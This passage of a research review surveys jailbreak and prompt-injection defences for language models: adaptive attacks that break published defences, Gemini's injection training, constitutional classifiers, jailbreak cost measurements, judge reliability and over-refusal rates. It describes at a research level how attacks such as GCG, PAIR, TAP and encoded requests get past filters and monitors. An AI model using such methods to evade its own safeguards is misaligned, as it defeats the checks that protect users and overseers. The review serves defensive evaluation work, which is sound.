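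These results are impressive for a single example, but all six strategies supplied training examples, so the experiment tested only variants of attacks the filter was trained on. To test wider transfer, one could repeat the training six times, leaving out a different strategy each time, and measure the attack success rate on the omitted strategy.

Responding quickly also helps only if the first successful attacks do limited damage. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate where a single answer could cause substantial harm. It suits misuse that requires many successful requests over a long period, since the developer then has time to react.

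### Training a model on the reasons for refusing

A model that understands why it should refuse might apply the same reasons to an unfamiliar prompt. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method based on this idea, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The training has four stages:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
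2. It gives a model the relevant safety policy along with each prompt, and collects answers whose reasoning refers to the policy.
3. It removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so the model has to learn the policy and how to apply it.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can see the policy scores the answers.

In OpenAI's main example, a user encodes a request for an untraceable payment method and tells the model not to reveal the decoded text. The model, o1, decodes the request in its chain of thought, recognises the trick, considers the policy and refuses. Encoded requests like this are a typical case of mismatched generalisation.

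OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar safety situations. Because o1 refused fewer harmless requests, general caution is unlikely to explain its resistance. But o1 was also more capable and spent longer on each answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching it the policy. A better control would be a copy of the same reasoning model trained on the same prompts and final answers, but with no policy in its reasoning.

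Two later studies give reasons for doubt. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that a model's activations at the start of its chain of thought largely indicate whether it will refuse, and that further thinking often changes little. If so, the benefit may come more from what the model learned in training than from its reasoning about a particular prompt. The method could still be useful, but there would be less reason to hope that a model can reason its way through an attack unlike anything in its training.

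*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) tested teaching models to reason about safety using only plain harmful requests. This restored much of the safety that a Llama model had lost during general reasoning training. The model was less robust on WildJailbreak, a dataset with nearly 5,000 jailbreak tactics, and training on the whole of a larger safety dataset made little difference. The paper suggests adding adversarial prompts to the training. This agrees with Dabas and colleagues' finding that more data doesn't make up for a narrow range of attacks, even when the training includes reasons.

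### Training on activations

Another approach is to train the model to process a jailbreak internally as if it were the plain request. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, do this with pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. If h is the trained model's activation and h₀ is the original model's, training minimises:

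loss = Σ |h(jailbreak) − h₀(plain request)|²

The sum covers every layer, but only the final tokens that both prompts share. There are usually about six, mainly the markers that end the user's turn and begin the model's. Intervening there makes sense because Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at those tokens.

The method resembles a summariser that works on activations instead of text. Like a summariser, it depends on the model refusing plain requests, but it leaves the user's full prompt available to the model, so harmless requests need not lose their details.

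Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models, each on about 100 pairs from PAIR and 100 harmless instructions. Fixed jailbreaks then succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of the five. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded almost every time on the undefended models but almost never on three of the defended ones. Training on the same pairs to reproduce the original model's written answers protected much less reliably against these attackers, so the training target mattered as well as the choice of attacks.

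The protection didn't seem to depend on sound reasoning. A defended model still refused when the researchers replaced its chain of thought with one in which the undefended model had decided to comply. This is encouraging because other attacks work by corrupting the reasoning. But the training pairs came from PAIR, which uses a language model to write prompts, and the trained attacker was also a language model writing prompts, so the results are much stronger evidence about prompts written by language models than about GCG or hand-written templates.

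*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trains a defence without any jailbreak prompts. It starts with the activations for harmful requests that a model refuses, and searches for different shifts that imitate a successful jailbreak. It then trains a steering mechanism to move the shifted activations back towards refusal while leaving those for harmless requests alone. The search and the training alternate, and the mechanism runs while the model is in use. ReFAT, by Yu, Do and colleagues, also alters activations during training, but it removes a single known direction, whereas this method searches for many.

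Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six well-known families of jailbreak. All six families count as held out because the training used none of their prompts, which makes this one of the cleaner tests of transfer. As training went on, the simulated activations also covered more of the space occupied by real jailbreaks, which may explain why the method works. But the method has the same weakness as the skill dictionary. A new attack could fall outside the space that the simulation covers, and there would then be no particular reason to expect the defence to stop it.

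### How far Gemini's training carried over

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind used broad adversarial training to teach Gemini 2.5 to ignore malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. The attacks tried to make Gemini send private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. A model can send such information without producing any content that its safety training forbids, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

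The researchers wrote conversations with different tools, histories and kinds of private information. They used three attack methods to find hidden instructions that worked, then generated thousands more from these. For each successful attack, they produced a safe response in which the model carried out the user's original request and ignored the hidden instruction. They trained Gemini on these examples with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

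The researchers left some tools out of the training to test whether its protection would extend to them. The training included attacks that misuse the email tool, but none that misuse the calendar tool. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Gemini 2.0, which did not have this training, followed by the rate on Gemini 2.5. The researchers ran the attacks afresh on each model.

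| Attack | Email (in training) | Calendar (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| TAP (fluent text) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (fluent text) | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The paper reports an average reduction of about 47 percentage points. The relative reduction averages about 54% but ranges from 5% to 100%. Protection against Beam Search carried over completely to the calendar, and Actor-Critic's success fell by 38% with both tools. Protection against TAP hardly carried over, with a reduction of 46% for email and 5% for the calendar.

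Gemini 2.5 had trained on examples from all three attack methods, so the table shows transfer to a new tool and not to a new attack family. Even with this training, TAP succeeded on more than half of the email tests. R2D2's weakness against PAIR and TAP had seemed to come from its lack of training on fluent attacks, but such attacks may simply be harder to train against, even when the training data includes them.

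Some of the difference between the two Gemini models may not come from the training. Gemini 2.5 is more capable, and the researchers suspect that this made the fluent attacks more effective, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow malicious ones better. If they are right, the training helped more than the table shows. Comparing Gemini 2.5 with a copy trained without the attacks would have isolated the training's effect.

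A simple warning in the prompt did far more against TAP in the calendar test. Telling the model not to reveal private information lowered ASR to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust.

Before running new attacks on Gemini 2.5, the researchers tried 1,799 prompts they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. These used five tools that were not in the training. ASR was 92% on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% on Gemini 2.5, so the training seemed to transfer very well to unfamiliar tools. The 94.6% for TAP comes from the best attack it found, so it is not directly comparable with the 18%, but the researchers write that testing only the old prompts would have led them to overestimate Gemini 2.5's robustness.

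## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Gemini 2.5 looked robust when Google DeepMind's researchers replayed old prompts, but much less robust when they ran new attacks. Tests of jailbreak defences often show the same gap. A fixed list of attacks, however varied, only shows how a defence handles those prompts, while a real attacker can keep searching for prompts that get past it.

A defence can have an ASR near zero on a fixed list of attacks and still fail on almost every request once an attacker searches for prompts that get through. Suppose a defence blocks all but one in a million rewordings of a request. It would have a 99% chance of blocking every rewording in a random list of 10,000. But an attacker who can tell which rewordings come closest to working can improve on those, and may find one that works in far fewer than a million tries. Adding more attack families makes the list a better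 sample of past attacks, but the list still can't include attacks that haven't yet been designed against this particular defence.

### A defence with one forbidden word

When a defence fails, it can be hard to tell whether the model misjudged what counts as harmful or failed to follow a clear rule. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) removed the first possibility by choosing a rule that needs no judgement: the model must never output the word "purple".

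One of their defences was a system prompt forbidding the word. On Llama-2, it blocked 86.3% of attacks using GCG strings that the researchers had optimised without the system prompt. When they ran GCG again with the prompt in place, the defence blocked only 0.7%.

Zeng and colleagues' system prompt stopped every GCG string tested on GPT-3.5, but those strings were also old, so the result is poor evidence of how well the prompt would work against an attacker who can search for new strings with it in place.

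Kim and colleagues also tested other defences on models they had fine-tuned to avoid the word. The table shows the share of attacks blocked, first with the old GCG strings and then with attacks adapted to each defence. Llama-IT is an instruction-tuned version of Meta's first Llama model.

| Defence | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.4% → 0% | 2.8% → 0% | 86.3% → 0.7% |
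| Paraphrasing | 100% → 10.2% | 100% → 37.5% | 99.6% → 17.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.7% | 100% → 24.2% |
| Training on GCG strings | 100% → 8.7% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 7.7% |

Paraphrasing is the closest of these to Zeng and colleagues' summarisers, because both use a second model to rewrite the prompt before the target sees it. It blocked almost every existing attack string, but most attacks got through once the researchers adapted them to the paraphraser. A summariser trained to discard everything except the core request might be harder to get past, but that would need a separate test with an attacker who knows about it.

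Training on GCG strings also weakened the defence against questions in French, another example of negative transfer. The researchers translated their questions into French and counted how often the models avoided the French word for purple. After the training, this fell from 98.2% to 68.1% on Llama-IT, from 99.6% to 24.6% on Vicuna and from 98.6% to 73.3% on Llama-2.

The defences did make some attacks require more computation. Against the original Llama-IT, GCG needed a string of 20 tokens and 100 steps of optimisation. It needed 100 tokens and 500 steps after ordinary fine-tuning, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after training on GCG strings. The extra computation was still modest, as each string took an average of about 12 hours on a single A100.

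### Twelve published defences

In the best-known test of adaptive attacks, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team used four kinds of attacker: gradient-based optimisation, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, an evolutionary search, and people. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. They allowed large amounts of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation it would take.

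Only two of the 12 were defences against jailbreaks, and both fell almost completely on HarmBench:

- RPO, the defensive string that Zhou, Li and Wang tuned against several attacks, let through 98% of attacks by reinforcement learning and 96% by gradient-based optimisation.
- Circuit Breakers trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful answers change, which disrupts those answers, while its representations of harmless text stay the same. Its attack success rate was 100%.

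In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, RPO's average ASR against held-out attacks was between 2% and 32%, depending on the model. Those attacks were new to RPO, but nobody had tailored them to it. Testing on held-out attacks is therefore a fair way to check whether protection extends to other existing attacks, but it does little to show whether that protection will last once attackers adapt.

The other ten defences were mainly against prompt injection, the kind of hidden instruction that Gemini was also trained to resist. Four of them are detectors, separate classifiers that label text as safe or malicious so that the system can block malicious text.

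| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% each |
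| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

These figures are not jailbreak success rates, and an instruction to delete a file gives a detector fewer signs of an attack than a request for a weapon does. The attacker also saw each detector's confidence score, which a company would not normally reveal. Still, the detector results are a reason for caution about Chu and colleagues' finding that Meta's Prompt-Guard stopped nearly every template-based jailbreak, because those templates already existed and nobody had adapted them to evade the classifier.

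People were the most reliable attackers. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, they succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people because it pools the attempts of more than 500 participants in a competition. The competition also tested prompt injection, so the gap may differ for jailbreaks. Still, a defence that survives an automated attack may fail against people.

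R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, also fell to an adaptive attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion in 2024.

### A layered defence with ten attempts

A defence that someone can eventually break may still be worth having, because it can make attacks take more effort, and a second layer may catch what the first one misses. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests how much protection such a layered defence gives. The defence marks the user's message as data and adds a safety reminder. The target model then checks its own answer in a fresh context and replaces it with a refusal if it classifies the answer as harmful.

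The attack success rate was measured on 300 HarmBench requests, first with one fixed prompt per request and then with up to ten attempts by an attacker model similar to PAIR.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
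| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

A developer who tested only with fixed prompts could have chosen the wrong defence. On Llama, self-reminders and spotlighting did equally well against fixed prompts, but spotlighting let through nearly twice as many requests as self-reminders when the attacker had ten attempts.

On Qwen, most of the adaptive attacker's gain over fixed prompts came from having more attempts rather than from learning about the defence. In a sample of 100 requests, fixed prompts broke the layered defence on 11. The adaptive attacker broke it on 41 when it knew only that each attempt had failed, and on 48 when it could read the model's replies. The difference between 41 and 48 is small enough to be chance.

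With the earlier correction for repeated attempts, the layered defence's relative reduction on Llama was almost the same with ten attempts (81%) as with fixed prompts (83%). On Qwen, it fell from 75% with fixed prompts to 56% with ten attempts. The correction is rough, but the difference between the models is large.

Adding the output check helped more than adding another defence to the prompt. On Qwen's fixed prompts, the ASR was 20.3% with spotlighting alone. Adding the self-reminder lowered it to 18.3%, while adding the output check lowered it to 9.7%. Defences that add instructions to the prompt tend to fail on the same requests. With ten attempts, 73% of the requests that got past spotlighting also got past the self-reminder.

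An earlier version of the defence used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The other layers did not run on prompts labelled safe, so one mistake by the classifier was enough to bypass them all.

The layered defence's main drawback was over-refusal. On 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The output check caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 refusals and four of Llama's 64, so combining it with lighter changes to the prompt might be a better compromise.

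Bayoumi and colleagues also took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed them against Llama with the same defence. Only 7% worked, whereas fresh attacks on Llama succeeded much more often. A developer who tested Llama with the Qwen attacks would have greatly overestimated its robustness, even though those prompts were written to beat the same defence.

### Training a model to fail harmlessly

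Another way to hinder attackers is to make a successful jailbreak less useful. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) created "honeypot" answers that look harmful to many automated judges but contain no workable instructions. Their training discourages honeypots, but discourages truly harmful answers more. If the model fails to refuse, it should therefore be more likely to give a useless answer.

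They added this training to Circuit Breakers and to a simpler defence that makes harmful answers less probable, then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each defended model. The first percentage in each cell is the average ASR across four judges. The second is the ASR from one of these judges, which counts only answers with usable harmful guidance.

| Defence | Llama-3 8B | Qwen-3 8B |
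|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% / 66.3% | 77.3% / 60.0% |
| Simple defence | 78.6% / 58.1% | 74.0% / 59.5% |
| Simple defence with honeypots | 59.9% / 32.2% | 53.0% / 39.0% |
| Circuit Breakers | 47.4% / 12.7% | 72.8% / 44.4% |
| Circuit Breakers with honeypots | 54.6% / 20.0% | 55.1% / 8.3% |

Honeypots helped in three of the four comparisons, but in the fourth they made Circuit Breakers worse on Llama. The researchers chose the settings using a different kind of attack, which adjusts the model's numerical inputs directly, and did not retune them for this attacker. The benefit therefore transfers between attacks to some extent, but not reliably.

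People also rated how usable the answers from attacks on Qwen were, on a scale from 0 to 4. Honeypots lowered the average rating from 2.43 to 1.71 with the simple defence and from 1.95 to 0.84 with Circuit Breakers. Accuracy on standard benchmarks of ordinary abilities fell only slightly, by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

These attackers learned from automated judges, some of which honeypots can fool. An attacker who checks whether each answer would work could keep searching until one does. In a separate test, the researchers optimised an attack directly for usable answers, and honeypots did not consistently help. The method may therefore waste the time of attackers who rely on automated judges, but there is less reason to expect it to stop an expert.

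Nasr and colleagues and Simko and colleagues both used reinforcement learning to attack Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues broke it on every request, while Simko and colleagues' attacker had an ASR of 38.1% on Llama, according to HarmBench's judge. The models and training settings may have differed, but the gap shows that readers can infer little about an attack's strength from the label "adaptive". Simko and colleagues' result alone would make Circuit Breakers look much more robust than it is.

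### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have faced some of the longest human testing of any jailbreak defence. They are filters trained on examples that Anthropic generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The first version checked prompts and answers separately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it cut ASR from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38% and compute use by 23.7%. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, and they found one.

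Further testing revealed attacks that exploited the separate checks of prompts and answers, since an answer can seem harmless when checked without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced filters that process the answer together with the prompt. The final version first runs a low-compute probe on the model's activations. If the probe flags an exchange, the system also runs a larger classifier and combines the two scores.

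Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, tried to find one method that would get the protected model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk break if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in ordinary use |
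|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers broke the final version once, which took 30 of the roughly 1,736 total hours of red-teaming. Nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions. The refusal rate was also much lower than for the other defences in this section, but it was measured on ordinary traffic, which contains far fewer borderline questions than tests of over-refusal do.

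We can't yet conclude from the data that the final version is harder to break than the separate filters. At the old rate of 0.019 breaks per thousand attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 breaks on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The true uncertainty is larger, because one skilled person can make thousands of related attempts. The saving in computation is much clearer, as the final version needs only 3.5% as much extra computation as the separate filters.

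A defence that survives a bounty programme may still be broken later. In the programme for the two-stage filter, no participant found a single method that got the model to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme later used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks.

Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise both the request and the answer, using a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the disguise, 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. An attacker may therefore get past the filter and still receive poor instructions, though the difference between the two attacks suggests that better ones could reduce accuracy less.

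These classifiers are designed to recognise a subject whatever jailbreak surrounds it, so they are more likely to work across attack families than filters that recognise familiar templates. However, there is no particular reason to expect classifiers trained on rules about weapons to block requests about other subjects.

### The effort needed to break current safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, experts broke the first system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method to break the second.

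AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then, so the improvement was only in how much effort a jailbreak took. Protection also varied by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the effort at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four companies' models in July 2026. It combined 67 known techniques at random and counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one subject. It also tested 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance.

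| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

For the last two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak in this way would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit based on finding none, so the real cost could be much higher.

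The result also doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the target. Timm and colleagues excluded any attack that changes its prompts in response to the target, so they tested only a very large list of known attacks. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. None of the 1,000 random combinations worked, but even if they were a fair sample, up to about 0.4% of all combinations, or some 400,000, could still be universal jailbreaks. An attacker who learns from each reply might find one of these sooner, or find a jailbreak that isn't on the list.

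However, repeated attempts can expose an attacker. AISI describes an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers but set off many flags while it searched. A company that monitors patterns across requests could suspend the account before the search succeeds. In Bayoumi and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's first attempt succeeded about as often as a fixed prompt, which suggests that stopping the attacker early would have kept the layered defence's ASR on Qwen much closer to 9.7% than to 45%. But attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, which makes the pattern harder to see, and a company can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers.

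## Measuring success and claiming general robustness

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on who judges the answers, how many attempts the attacker gets and which prompts the researchers choose. Each can make a defence seem to transfer to other jailbreaks when it doesn't, or hide transfer that is real.

### How far judges disagree

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 answers that GPT-4o-mini gave to jailbreak prompts. They left out obvious refusals, which almost any judge recognises. They labelled an answer a success only if it responded clearly and completely to the original harmful question. By this standard, 73 answers (22%) were successes.

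They then ran several automated judges on the same answers. Precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that it reports. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the ASR that someone relying on each judge would have published.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97% | 93% | 95% | 22% |
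| StrongREJECT | 81% | 69% | 26% | 8% |
| HarmBench's judge prompt | 80% | 53% | 81% | 34% |
| Llama Guard, with a keyword check for refusals | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29% | 24% | 99% | 92% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge detects successful jailbreaks when most attempts fail. Llama Guard labelled all 330 answers as failures and was still 78% accurate, because 257 of them were failures. HarmBench's judge prompt was only slightly more accurate, and nearly half of the answers it labelled as successes were failures.

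JailbreakRadar's judge can count an answer as a successful jailbreak even if it only expresses willingness to help. Chu and colleagues used this judge when they tested eight defences together, so some of the PAIR attacks that got past all eight may have produced answers that expressed willingness but gave little actual help.

Strict rules for counting successful jailbreaks can miss harmful answers. Zeng and colleagues counted only the top score of 5 as a success, so a defence that turned every 5 into a 4 would have cut their ASR to zero, even if many of the answers were still harmful.

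The model that applies a judge's instructions matters too. Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT in 2024 because an answer can avoid refusing and still be useless to an attacker. It scores refusals as zero and rates other answers for how specific and convincing they are. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran StrongREJECT with an uncensored Qwen model on the answers collected for *JailMeter*. Mu measured an accuracy of 93%, compared with the 81% Huang and colleagues got with GPT-4o-mini. A paper that uses StrongREJECT therefore needs to name the model that applied it to fully identify its judge.

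Mu compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and marks the answer to each, was the most accurate. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. JADES beat JailMeter on JailMeter's own data, so JailMeter's 97% may also depend on the model running it.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges on 596 human-labelled answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the successful jailbreaks, while three general chat models found between 6% and 65%. The paper recommends reporting the judge's precision and recall alongside every attack success rate.

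### How a change of judge can reverse a ranking

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors affect a measured ASR. If the false-alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge reports as successes, then on average:

measured ASR = recall × true ASR + false-alarm rate × (1 − true ASR)

In an invented example, defence A lets through 20% of attacks and defence B lets through 10%. The target either refuses or answers fully under A, but under B it often gives a cooperative reply that contains nothing useful, as could happen if a summariser turned the harmful request into a milder question. Both judges below have a recall of 90%, but the lenient one often mistakes these useless replies for successful attacks.

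| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 20% | 10% |
| Careful judge (5% false alarms on both) | 22% | 13.5% |
| Lenient judge (5% on A, 40% on B) | 22% | 45% |

For B, the lenient judge's figure is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.45. B is the better defence, but a researcher using the lenient judge would choose A.

This reversal happens because the lenient judge has different error rates on the two defences. If its recall and false-alarm rate were the same for both defences, and its recall were higher than its false-alarm rate, the defence with the higher true ASR would also have the higher measured ASR on average. Researchers therefore need to check a judge's recall and false-alarm rate on answers from each defended system, because overall accuracy is not enough. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems with a true ASR of 50%,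 yet the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%.

They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Defences can also change a model's answering style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) notes that the nonsense a model produces after Circuit Breakers training may be harder to judge.

Judge errors can also make a defence seem to transfer less well than it does. Suppose a defence cuts the true ASR from 50% to 2%, a relative reduction of 96%. With a judge that has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, the measured ASR would fall from 47.5% to 6.7%, a reduction of only 86%. The judge's precision would drop from 95% to 27%, because false alarms would outnumber the few remaining real successes. A researcher who corrected both results using the precision measured on the undefended model would still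 overstate how many attacks got through the defence.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from attacks on four open models and found that the judges did little better than chance. Another judge had already flagged all the answers as harmful, so the sample left out most of the easy refusals, and the same judges would probably be more accurate on a full set. The study also found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong, so Franco's rule that four of five judges must agree may not remove every false success.

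### What happens as attempts increase

An attack with a success rate of p = 1% per attempt has an ASR of 63% after 100 independent attempts, by the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)^K. Real ASR usually rises more slowly than this formula predicts from the average p, because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. Suppose an attack works on 2% of attempts for half the requests and never works for the rest. The average is still 1% per attempt, but the ASR after 100 attempts is only 43%.

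Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, studied this effect in five open models with three to nine billion parameters, using an attack that tries each request repeatedly with random noise added to the model's input. Earlier researchers had described such attacks with a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of unbroken requests by the same factor. Biroli found that this factor grows as attempts increase, and proposed a formula based on how widely the requests vary in difficulty.

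Biroli fitted this formula to results from at most 100 noisy versions of each request and used it to predict results for up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, it typically predicted the share of requests still unbroken to within a factor of about 1.2. The best earlier formula was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. Small test sets distort the far end of these curves, because eventually the curve describes only the hardest request. Biroli's formula doesn't apply to attacks that refine earlier attempts, such as PAIR and GCG.

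Because requests vary in difficulty, the ranking of two defences can reverse as the attacker makes more attempts. Suppose one defence leaves every request with a 1% chance of success per attempt, while another leaves a fifth of requests with a 50% chance and blocks the rest completely. After one attempt, the ASRs are 1% and 10%, so the first defence looks far better. After 100 attempts, they are 63% and 20%. A developer who expects persistent attackers should therefore choose the second.

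False alarms build up over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, an attack that never works will have an apparent ASR of about 63% after 100 attempts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of the prompt had the highest ASR of all the attacks before a correction for the judge's precision and the lowest after it.

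Repeated attempts can also make an elaborate jailbreak look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 questions to Llama-2 without any jailbreak text, 50 times each, with highly random sampling. At least one attempt succeeded on 83% of the questions, close to the 88% that Chu and colleagues reported for the best of their 17 jailbreaks. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. But a test of a defence should repeat plain requests as many times as the jailbreaks, to show how much of the jailbreaks' success comes from repetition alone.

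### Refusing whatever looks like a jailbreak

A defence can score well by recognising the text around a request and ignoring the request itself. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a harm detector that flagged 78% of harmless but provocative prompts when they appeared inside a jailbreak template. After the detector was trained on harmless prompts in templates, the rate fell to 0%. Both versions caught every harmful request in a template, so measuring only ASR would not have revealed the difference.

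A defence that refuses anything persuasive is likely to turn away more legitimate users than one that refuses all long role-play templates. Many people give honest reasons for a sensitive request, but few put an ordinary question inside such a template.

The choice of harmless prompts in a test can hide over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested self-reminders and RPO, the tuned defensive string, on diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing from left to right. With either defence, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming tasks. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, self-reminders raised the refusal rate by 8.3 percentage points and RPO raised it by 16.1. RPO's small effect on GPT-4's MT-Bench score had not indicated this over-refusal.

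Over-refusal can count as a success if the "harmful" test requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues' questions include one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering their ten questions about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, with seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A defence that refused all ten would achieve a perfect ASR of 0% on them, partly by turning away legitimate users.

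### Comparing the same request with and without an attack

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, uses a paired design to separate the effect of a jailbreak from a model's ordinary behaviour. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, with 24 from each of 11 categories such as violent crime and hate. Each model received the requests both plainly and inside jailbreaks, under the same settings and with the same judges. The published results cover 11 attacks. The difference between the two conditions is the resilience gap:

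resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for plain requests to 18.7% under attack. The increase was much larger for violent crime, from 1.6% to 16.7%. For sexual content, the share fell from 20.3% to 17.7%.

Three models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons but could not determine which was right. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks, or they may have failed to understand the altered requests. The judges may also have failed to decode some harmful answers. Sending harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks would help separate the explanations that concern the models:

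| What determines the model's response | Harmful request, plain | Harmful request in a jailbreak | Harmless request in a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the request | refuses | refuses | answers |
| Wording typical of jailbreaks | sometimes answers | refuses | refuses |
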